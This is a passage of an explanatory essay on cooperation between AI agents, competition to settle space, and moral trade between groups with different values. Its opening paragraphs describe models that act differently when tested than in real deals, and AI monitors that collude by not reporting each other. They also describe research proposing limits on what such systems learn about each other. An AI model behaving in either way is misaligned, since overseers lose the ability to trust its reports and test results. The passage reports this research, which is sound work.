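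An agent that cannot get such a copy may still be able to test the other from outside. Duclaux and colleagues prove that testing does not help if each owner can change what its program does in the real game without changing what the other side observes. The possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if neither program could observe the other, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. A model that can tell a test from a real deal could cooperate in the test and defect in the deal. Partial information can still help when it reveals something about real behaviour. In the researchers' experiments, cooperation rose as programs learned more about each other, with narrow exceptions.

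An owner could avoid the problem by having a language model write a short program and letting only that program act. Oesterheld suggests, for example, that a charity could publish the code that decides how much it gives to other charities. The other side must be sure that the published program is the one that will run. Barasz and colleagues considered the perfectly reliable exchange of code one of the most artificial features of their model.

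Duclaux and colleagues study this kind of cooperation partly to prevent it. When one AI system checks another's work, each may have an incentive to report the other, even though both would better achieve their own goals if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which people want the systems to defect by reporting each other. The researchers therefore suggest limiting how much such systems can learn about each other. Two trading partners, by contrast, would want their agents to reveal as much as possible.

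## Competition to settle space

Groups settling different galaxies could not reach a deal as quickly as two programs that exchange code, because a message to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes 2.5 million years to arrive. They would also have no court with authority over both groups. The stakes may be far larger than in any market, since whoever settles a galaxy could determine what exists there for billions of years. Nobody has sent settlers even to another planet, so the evidence consists of models, physical limits and comparisons with evolution.

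### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models the stars as an unmanaged commons. Ships land at *oases*, such as stars with usable material around them, and build colonies that launch more ships. The first ship to land at an oasis gets it. Hanson assumes there are no property rights in empty oases, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

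Suppose the oases are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. One group launches new ships after 5 years at each oasis. Another spends an extra 5 years at each oasis building a city before it launches. The hurried group covers 10,000 light-years in 25,000 years, while the city builders need 30,000, so the hurried group has already landed at each new oasis the city builders reach.

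Speed also uses up resources. If a colony has resources *R* after *s* years, each ship costs *C*, and *A* ships must set out for one to survive, the colony can expect to found

*G* = *R*(*s*)/(*C* × *A*)

new colonies. The leading edge goes to whichever strategy covers the most distance per year while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were 2, some colonists could launch earlier with half as many ships, still replace themselves and pull ahead. In the long run, each colony at the leading edge therefore founds only one other on average, and the rest of its ships die on the way.

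Colonists would make enormous sacrifices to improve those odds. If one ship in a trillion survives a flight, halving the danger per light-year raises the survival rate to one in a million, so each sturdier ship would be worth up to a million times the price.

Colonists don't have to want this outcome for it to happen. It follows if their values vary or change, colonies are free to act on those values, and the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest colonies to take over the leading edge. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences rush to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

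Settlers with other aims could arrive later and use the surviving trunks, which makes the outcome less bleak. A wave of settlers that left the same place at 79 per cent of the speed would cover about half the volume, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49. Hanson says he did not consider such waves very carefully, and he also left out coordination among colonies. He offered the model partly to explain why we see no aliens. It predicts a wall of frontier activity somewhere in the sky, but nobody has reported one.

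Selection also needs many generations. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* points out that Hanson's ships go through many generations because they make short hops, whereas long-range settlement involves only a few. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would then copy itself and send the copies to the stars of that galaxy. Values have much less opportunity to change over these two generations than over thousands.

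### What selection might remove

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that competition could gradually eliminate everything that makes life worth living, even while it produced increasingly intelligent and complex things. In one of his scenarios, minds that run as software replace parts of themselves with standard modules that do the same work more efficiently, until no conscious minds are left. In another, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play, art and conversation no longer give them an advantage.

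A small disadvantage in growth rate, if it lasts, can leave one population much smaller than another. Suppose two populations start out equal, and one grows by 2 per cent a year while the other grows by 1.8 per cent because it spends some of its income on music. After 1,000 years, the first is about seven times as large.

Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. It could be a democratic government, a dictatorship or an AI system. A singleton could use taxes and subsidies to make worthwhile ways of life competitive again. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says it could also solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve. But he adds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, so there is no assurance that it would use its power in these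 ways.

### Wasteful races and handicaps

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that fears about competition often mix up two problems. One is a wasteful race that leaves every competitor worse off. The other is that good values may put the people who hold them at a disadvantage, so that they lose even when there is no waste.

A wasteful race is a social dilemma. Suppose two groups can settle 100 galaxies between them. If both travel slowly, each gets 50. If only one burns 40 per cent of each galaxy's resources to travel faster, it reaches 90 galaxies and has the equivalent of 54 left to use, while the other gets 10. If both do this, each reaches 50 and has the equivalent of 30 left. Carlsmith is hopeful about such cases, because nobody wants the waste and better technology may make promises easier to keep.

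An agreement would save resources but wouldn't lead the groups to put them to better use. If both groups wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal that a powerful AI might have, they would save the equivalent of 40 galaxies and use it to make more paperclips.

Handicaps are harder to deal with, because the group with the advantage has no reason to give it up. Carlsmith gives several examples. A group that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both. The fastest way to expand may involve suffering or tyranny. Some groups will want to protect fragile human bodies, which gives their enemies an easy target. A group may also fall behind its rivals if it takes time to ask whether its plan is right.

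### Copying the winning strategy

Good values put a group at little disadvantage if it can copy whatever strategies work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar influence. "Stealing" here means copying. For example, a group that wants happy lives and one that wants paperclips can both begin by gathering energy, building ships and defending themselves. They need to differ only in what they eventually do with the resources.

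Carlsmith expects AI systems to outperform people at almost every job, but these systems could still compete on behalf of human values, just as a security guard protects children on behalf of their parents.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a sophisticated strategy well enough to copy it. An AI system that respected their mistakes would then do worse than one that pursued its own goals without interference. Dai also pointed out that gaining influence is not the same as using it well. Christiano shared part of this worry. He thought some people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

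Carl Shulman had already applied similar reasoning to space on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined two neighbouring civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman advises the Eudaimonians to travel at close to top speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then to spend resources on welfare.

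The instructions for creating those lives would add almost nothing to a probe's weight, because a probe that can cross space and build copies of itself already has to carry a vast store of information. Shulman estimates that the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts, which would matter far less than accidents along the way.

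In endless space even this difference would eventually be decisive, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one. If they start a distance *d* apart and one is faster by a fraction *f*, the faster one overtakes the slower on the far side once the slower has travelled *d*/*f*. With a 10 light-year separation, this happens after 1,000 light-years if the advantage is 1 per cent, and after 10 trillion light-years if it is a trillionth. Shulman notes that the expansion of the universe limits travellers to galaxies within a few billion light-years, so the Locusts would run out of space before then.

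Hanson agreed in the comments, provided that the patient settlers start with a large part of the frontier and compete as aggressively as everyone else until they are too far behind for speed to matter. He thought this would require a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person that patient.

Shulman also expects probes to keep their original goals, because computers can compare copies and correct errors, which makes mutations much rarer than in animals. However, error correction does not protect against deliberate redesign. A group that does not care what its successors value can improve them faster than one that has to check every new design for unwanted goals.

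### Locusts

Carlsmith also treats locusts as the hardest case. Paperclip makers have a reason to save fuel because they want something left to turn into paperclips, but locusts value expansion itself. In the example with 100 galaxies, if the locusts burn everything they reach and get to 80 galaxies, a good group that burns 40 per cent reaches the other 20 and has the equivalent of 12 left to use. If the good group copies the locusts and burns everything too, it reaches 50 but has nothing left to use.

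Carlsmith thinks locusts cannot be persuaded to slow down, because they want to race. But that depends on exactly what they value. Locusts that cared only about how much territory they reached might agree to travel slowly in return for a larger share.

Shulman answers that settlers can burn the early galaxies and save the later ones. If galaxies are equally dense everywhere, the inner half of the radius contains one eighth of the volume, so a group could burn everything there and still have seven eighths of the volume ahead of it. This estimate is optimistic, because the locusts would keep burning galaxies in the outer half and take more than an equal share of it. But extra speed becomes less valuable as fewer galaxies remain unclaimed, so the good group can burn less and less as it goes.

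Carlsmith admits that locusts are a convenient choice of opponent, since almost any values will lose to some competitor if a critic can design it, and perhaps nobody will ever build locusts. But he sees pressure toward values like theirs, because agents that come to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that value it only as a means.

### Whether settlers can defend their territory

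As an illustration, Carlsmith suggests that locusts might gain a 1 per cent increase in speed by burning a galaxy. If one group travels at 98 per cent of the speed of light and another is 1 per cent faster, the faster group reaches a point a billion light-years away about ten million years earlier, ignoring the expansion of the universe. How much this lead matters depends on whether settlers can defend their territory. If they can, locusts keep whatever they reach first, but good settlers also keep their own galaxies and can stop racing and enjoy them. If they can't, everyone has to go on building weapons, which locusts may be happy to do.

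One reply to Carlsmith estimates about an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage, because whoever arrives first can protect a region with a small part of its resources, while an attacker has to send weapons across enormous distances. On this estimate, allowing locusts to compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by roughly 20 per cent.

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), argues at greater length that defence seems mostly to have the advantage, using a war between two equally advanced galaxies. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains the analysis with two galaxies as far apart as Andromeda and ours. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to aim it using information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would then take another 2.5 million years to reach its target.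 The beam could hit a planet, whose orbit is predictable, but not billions of habitats that keep changing course.

Fast projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but one travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would give more than 250,000 years of warning if the defenders saw the launch, and a small push would make it miss. Invasion ships are even worse for the attacker. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge, who points out that the ships must carry fuel for braking, which the attacker also has to accelerate. Wiblin adds that the exhaust would reveal their position for thousands of years.

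An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that Millidge greatly underestimates how much a laser beam spreads. The radius of the beam's spot is 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the mirror. At 2.5 million light-years, an infrared laser with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre and a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot with a radius of about 29 million kilometres, more than 4,000 times the radius of the Earth.

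The critique also says that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, which is much more than a small push. But accelerating it to 90 per cent of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, a million times as much, so the defender still has a large advantage. The critique still concludes that defence probably wins. Its more serious objection is that Millidge assumes two equally strong galaxies, when real opponents would probably be unequal.

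Defenders also have much less time when the attacker is close. A projectile launched at 90 per cent of the speed of light from a star 10 light-years away would leave them just over a year of warning. *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. This prediction is more plausible for young colonies around neighbouring stars than for mature galaxies. The philosopher Émile P. Torres similarly argues in Nautilus that settling space could make human extinction more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this argument largely flawed and contends that delaying settlement is more dangerous, though it agrees that planners should consider the risk of vast suffering.

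Defending territory does not help against a weapon that destroys the territory itself. Such a weapon might trigger *vacuum decay*, in which empty space falls into a lower-energy state and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The person who gave defence an 80 per cent chance also gave about a 40 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could cause something like this. If so, a small group could threaten everybody, and peaceful galaxies might need a common police force even if none could conquer another.

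If defence wins, Wiblin expects the universe to become stable, with whoever settles a galaxy first usually keeping it. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another. But a few million years of settlement would then determine how most resources are used for the rest of time, and liberating a galaxy first settled by cruel rulers would be as hard as conquering any other.

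### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson modeled a destructive race in 1998, but he opposes a world government to protect shared values from competition. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people have always used norms to suppress dangerous rivalry and called this "good", while rivalry drove most adaptation. In his account, foragers competed through hidden politics, farmers through war and industrial societies through capitalism.

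Hanson thinks that modern values face too little selection and are drifting in ways that make societies less able to survive. A world government set up to protect those values would be protecting something already changing fast. Anyone who wants to preserve an unusual feature of our civilisation, such as open inquiry, would have to combine it with habits that help a society last. He considers capitalism the strongest force for producing such habits, so he wants it to run most things.

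This is a good reason not to make anyone's current values permanent. A world government founded in 1700 to protect the values of its day might have protected slavery. But a value can help a society survive without being good, and Hanson himself expects to keep some of what people now find precious only "if we are lucky". The competition he favours also differs from the race in his model, since capitalism depends on property rights, while his settlers burn the stars because nobody can enforce such rights.

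### The dangers of preventing competition

Carlsmith would accept more control than Hanson, though the prospect frightens him. To stop locusts from winning, some authority would have to prevent anyone from creating them, or limit growth, weapons and settlement. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him. The authority might become totalitarian. It might also behave like a protected monopoly and suppress experiments that would have shown people a better way to live.

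It would also need the extraordinary competence to foresee which values will become dangerous, prevent rivalry among its own officials, and keep its purpose for ages while remaining able to learn. If it made its own people less competitive, they might lose to aliens without such limits, although Carlsmith suspects there are no aliens within reach. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

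Controls would have to be in place before the ships leave. If a rogue probe departs at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a police ship with the same top speed can never catch it, and a radio message sent a year later takes 99 years to reach it. Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities among settlers will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Waiting until everyone agrees on the right values is also risky, because a group that does not wait may launch first.

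A ban on locusts alone would leave everyone else free to compete, so it is less threatening than general control over growth. But inspectors would have to work out what every probe's AI system really values, which nobody can do reliably today. They could also stop any rival's launch by calling the probe a locust.

### What might survive because it is useful

How bad unrestrained competition would be depends partly on what it takes to win. Even locusts have to design ships and solve unfamiliar problems, so the most dangerous ones would probably be very intelligent. Carlsmith leaves open whether they would also be conscious. Competition for intelligence would preserve consciousness if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree. But if other machinery can do the same work as consciousness with fewer resources, Bostrom's standard modules would replace it.

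Cooperation is more likely to survive because it is often useful. A colony that avoids internal fighting can launch more ships, and in Nowak's model of group selection, groups of cooperators displace other groups. One reader of Hanson's post asked why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" traits are more adaptive. But cooperation that survives because it is useful may not extend to those who have nothing to offer and cannot retaliate. Carlsmith doubts that competition would preserve pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak. He suggests that a world of locusts might be like wild nature, varied and constantly changing, but with much that many people find terrible.

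If consciousness did survive, it could make the outcome worse. A reader of Shulman's blog worried that a conscious probe running out of energy might feel as if it were starving to death. In Hanson's model, nearly every ship at the leading edge is lost in flight. Shulman answered that probes would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so the happy lives that the Eudaimonians, unlike the Locusts, later created would far outweigh any suffering on the way.

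## Bargaining between groups with different moral views

Most moral disagreements leave room for a deal. Someone who wants to protect wild forests and someone who wants to end poverty have different goals, but neither has to defeat the other. If groups like these traded what they cared about less for what they cared about more, each might get a future it considers nearly as good as possible. There is less room for a deal with a group that values expansion for its own sake, because its neighbours may have nothing to offer it.

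### Trades between people who disagree

Ord (2015) introduces the term *moral trade* for trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the change for its own sake, but both think the deal makes the world better.

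Direct opponents can also trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that fights gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for it. The donations roughly cancel out, so both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if they disagree about how effective each side's campaigners are. If each thinks their own side's are twice as effective, each will see the two donations as a net gain of $500 for their own cause. Each should still agree to the trade if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

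Moral trades require more trust than buying fruit. Victoria cannot see what Paul eats, though he could put down a deposit that he would lose if she caught him cheating. She must also believe that he would not have become a vegetarian without the trade, which she cannot verify through a contract. And someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

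Few markets for moral trade have existed. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters in different states. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader in return. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match donations to Republicans with donations to Democrats and send the matched money to charity. It closed before making any trades, and Ord presumes it did so because of unresolved legal questions.

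### Compromise instead of a contest

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to groups that compete to control the whole future. In its example, deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each group has a 50 per cent chance of building the first artificial general intelligence and imposing its values. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, the contest has an expected value of 50 for each group.

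But the ecologists care more about rare species and large animals than about the number of insects. The two groups could agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik suggests that this might be worth about 60 to each side.

How the groups divide the gains depends on what each could expect without a deal. The *Nash bargaining solution*, one standard way to divide them, is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In Tomasik's example, if the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning the contest, they can expect 80 from it and the welfarists 20. The Nash solution then gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists gain more from the deal but still end up with much less. Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" in such bargains, so the terms depend on which group is stronger,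 not on which is correct about animals.

Writing on Econlib (2009), a colleague of Robin Hanson's doubted that every side can expect to gain from compromise, because some may have an advantage in conflict and it takes only one willing combatant to start a fight. But even a side with that advantage has a reason to make a deal, since it can demand better terms, as the ecologists do in Tomasik's example. Overconfidence is a bigger problem. If both groups believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning, no deal in that example gives each of them as much as it expects to get from fighting.

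Some agents would rather gamble on getting everything than accept a guaranteed share. Suppose a group thinks the value of a mind grows with the square of its size. If all the matter available is *M*, a 50 per cent chance of getting everything is worth *M*²/2 to this group, and a guaranteed half is worth only *M*²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. People with sacred values are more common, and offering them money for a concession tends to make them less willing to concede. They are more open to a deal in which the other side also gives up something sacred.

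### Dividing 1,000 galaxies

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine how far such deals could improve the long-term future. The research organisation Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published the paper. In one example, people with ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, settle every other galaxy within reach.

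Suppose a group of homebodies and a group of utilitarians split 1,000 galaxies equally, including the ones nearest to Earth. The homebodies want a flourishing civilisation close to home, and soon. Ten galaxies would satisfy them almost completely. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally and do not mind waiting, so their 500 galaxies give them 50 per cent of their ideal.

Each group owns five of the ten nearest galaxies. The homebodies now offer their other 495 galaxies in exchange for getting the utilitarians' five immediately. The utilitarians end up with 990 galaxies, or 99 per cent of their ideal. The homebodies give up galaxies they would hardly have used, which might be a loss of 1 per cent of their ideal. If having all the nearest galaxies immediately is worth 2 per cent to them, they also come out slightly ahead.

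Forethought calls two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. Groups can also gain from trade if one is more willing to take risks than the other, or if they need different materials. Tomasik imagines one group that wants planets for their iron and carbon and another that wants stars for their energy.

A second pair of groups has much less to trade. One cares only about filling galaxies with bliss, and the other cares only about filling them with wisdom. Each group values all galaxies equally. If each gets 500 galaxies, each achieves 50 per cent of its ideal, and neither can gain a galaxy without the other losing one. Even the certainty of a deal has no value to them, because each group values a guaranteed half exactly as much as a 50 per cent chance of everything.

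The two groups can both gain only if some use of a galaxy serves them both. Suppose that minds can be both blissful and wise, and that a galaxy full of them is worth 80 per cent as much to each group as a galaxy devoted to its own goal. Filling all 1,000 galaxies with such minds gives each group 80 per cent of its ideal. If the figure were 40 per cent, the groups would do better to keep their galaxies separate. In general, a shared use can leave both groups better off than separate use when their percentages add up to more than 100.

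MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "hybrid good", and they doubt that groups like these will often find one, because the most efficient way to produce bliss is probably very specific, and so is the most efficient way to produce wisdom. Views that look similar can be harder to reconcile than views that look different. For example, two people who each want everyone to worship their own god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

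Much therefore depends on how many people will hold *linear* views, on which twice the resources are always twice as good. Such views are unusual today, but wealth could make them more common, because people who have everything they need will spend more on whatever they never get enough of. These views need not be altruistic, since someone might just want to own as many galaxies as possible. Great wealth does not reliably make people generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn.

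MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic in the relevant sense, altruists might make up one in 100 of the people with linear views. If everyone else sold nearly all their galaxies to people with linear views, in proportion to their numbers, the altruists' share of the universe would rise from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, leaving about 99 per cent to people with other goals.

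### Why bargaining matters

Trade would be less important if everyone eventually agreed about what is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that this is unlikely. People agree that health and wealth are good partly because both help with almost any goal. Once everyone is healthy and rich, people who value pleasure and people who value getting what they want may choose very different lives. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

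If there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it do not want to act on it. If there isn't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral conclusions.

Forethought also considers whether self-interest alone could produce a good outcome. Trade has made humanity far richer even though few people were trying to enrich the world, and perhaps wellbeing could increase in the same way. But self-interested people have no reason to create additional happy lives unless they benefit. They may also create bad lives, such as those of digital servants, if these are useful to them.

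The essay says self-interest might come close to the best result if three assumptions all held: wellbeing is all that matters, people recognise good experiences as good by having them, and the people making the choices could have the best experiences themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in the first two but are not confident in either. They expect self-interest to produce a world that may be much better than today's but still only a fraction as good as it could be.

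They think the most likely route to a near-best future is that some people work out what is good, care about achieving it, and trade with everyone else. Advanced AI could help by finding deals, making them easier to negotiate, and enforcing contracts so that nobody can break them.

### Threats

Bargaining starts from what each side would do without a deal, and a threat makes that starting point worse for the other side. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob pays her.

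Suppose two groups own 500 galaxies each, and the first threatens to fill ten of its own with suffering. The second group considers a galaxy of suffering 100 times as bad as a galaxy of happiness is good. If the first group carries out the threat, the future's value to the second group falls from 500 to −500, so the second group would do better to surrender every galaxy it owns. The first group would lose the use of only ten galaxies by carrying out the threat.

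The people who care most about preventing suffering are the easiest to extort, and they may also be less willing to make threats themselves. They could lose most of their resources to people who make threats, even if nobody ever carried one out.

Threats that are carried out could be even worse. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) considers a future in which such threats use up 1 per cent of all resources. With 1,000 galaxies, that leaves 990 good ones and ten terrible ones. If good and bad count equally, the total is 990 − 10 = 980, only 2 per cent below the maximum. If bad counts 100 times as much, the total is 990 − 1,000 = −10, so an empty universe would be better. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness, which would make the loss between 5 and 11 per cent.

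Threats are even more damaging on some views that limit how much value good things can add. If such a view counts bad things separately and without limit, enough of them can outweigh any amount of good. Without threats, these views would be among the easiest to satisfy through trade.

A law against extortion would help, but one that covers every harmful threat is hard to write. For example, Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be miserable unless she gives him money, even if this upsets her. Safe Pareto improvements might make carried-out threats less destructive, if both sides can commit to them in advance. Forethought has not studied threats in depth. It notes that researchers publish little on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

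### Who takes part, and when

Moral trade also requires that people with good values have something to trade. Suppose 1 per cent of people hold the correct moral view and that, if everyone shares power equally, this group can use its 1 per cent of the power to trade for a future half as good as the best one. If instead one person chosen at random rules alone and never trades, there is a 1 per cent chance of the best future. If all other rulers would produce nothing of value, the expected value is 1 per cent of that future's value, compared with 50 per cent when power is shared.

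OscarD, a commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, spelled out this reasoning, and MacAskill confirmed that he and Moorhouse had meant it. Concentrating power makes the outcome riskier without changing the average share that good people hold, and trade makes a small share of power unusually valuable. People who seek power may also have worse values than average.

Democracy does not remove the problem, because a homebody majority could ban the minds that the utilitarians want to create, even in galaxies no homebody will ever visit. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to banning psychedelic drugs, which a minority values highly and most people don't want.

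Groups with different moral views have two reasons to bargain early. Most people today are far from having everything they need, so a modest share of the universe would satisfy them. They also do not know what they will want after long reflection, which gives them a reason to agree to fair rules. But an early agreement that nobody can reverse would preserve mistakes that later reflection might have corrected.

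Tomasik likewise thinks the universe would be easiest to divide before the first probes leave. Later, representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would need about 110 million years to travel to a meeting as radio signals and send the decisions home. Nobody could easily check afterwards whether distant regions had kept their promises, and Tomasik doubts that agents there would keep the same goals for billions of years. There might be no bargain at all if whoever reaches space first could lock everyone else out, a question Forethought addressed in an October 2026 article.

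Some of those with the most at stake can never bargain. Farm animals and future people have nothing to offer, like C, who lived beside the traders' road and owned nothing. Digital minds might be able to speak for themselves, but their designers could build them never to complain. Trade protects such beings only if somebody with resources cares about them. If treating digital minds well costs little, even a small minority who care could pay everyone else to do it.

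### What is good for the bargainers and what is good

The deal between the homebodies and the utilitarians gives each group about 99 per cent of what it wants, but the future may still be much less than 99 per cent as good as it could be. If the utilitarians fill their 990 galaxies with minds that suffer in a way neither group recognises, the outcome will be catastrophic even though both groups are satisfied with it.

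Ord says that moral trade guarantees an improvement only in the view of the people who trade. He thinks such trades are unlikely to make the world worse overall, because people's views probably cluster near the correct moral view, if there is one, and because many trades also please people who took no part in them. This argument is convincing for Victoria and Paul's trade, since few people object to less animal suffering or less poverty. It is less convincing for trades that concern minds unlike any that exist today, because people have had little chance to form sensible views about them.

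Forethought therefore distinguishes how much traders gain from how good the world is after they trade, judged by the correct moral view. Someone who doubts that any moral view is objectively correct can instead judge the world by what they would want after ideal reflection. The distinction still holds, because the bargainers may want something else.

### How good a future to expect

MacAskill estimates that if humanity avoids catastrophes such as extinction, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. In a 2022 book he put it below 1 per cent. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and closer analysis then lowered it a little. The figure is a personal judgement, not the result of a formal model.

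MacAskill's estimate depends on an unusual scale. A future is worth 10 per cent of the best one if getting it for certain is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion free and wonderfully happy people, with no war and very little suffering. Its authors admit that they intuitively much prefer this utopia to the gamble, which would make it worth more than 10 per cent, but they argue that this intuition is mistaken. Readers who trust the intuition have a good reason to reject the estimate as too low.

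Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* sets out the full argument against the intuition. A future can go badly wrong in many separate ways. People might mistreat digital minds, for example, or create far too few happy lives. If the value of the future is the product of many such factors, doing fairly well on all of them is not enough, because seven factors at 70 per cent each multiply to only about 8 per cent.

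Some readers are more hopeful. OscarD suggests that people may think more carefully about ethics as their lives improve, and that a few people who sincerely seek the truth could slowly persuade the rest. Moorhouse replies that the very rich still spend their time on other things, and that bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones. Another reader thinks that minds like ours might agree on a universe where everyone lives in a simulated world they choose. That would be an enormous hybrid good, though people who think the purpose of the universe is to worship one god would presumably reject it.

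More pessimistic critics object that the product of factors can never fall below zero, while the value of the real future could. Humanity might spread suffering wild animals to other planets, or punish wrongdoers on a vast scale. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem, saying that his claim that trade is enough to lift the expected value comfortably above 1 per cent sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering, which he called "a big caveat". One critic adds that moral trade matters only if some people, but not most, hold the correct view and have considerable power, which may be unlikely.

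In April 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to question Moorhouse about the series. One reader asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future that humanity will probably miss, instead of making reliable improvements to the present world. Moorhouse agreed that some attempts to reach the best future would be reckless, such as giving all power to one ruler and hoping for good decisions. He hoped that mostly the same actions would serve both aims, since concentrated power looks bad for both.
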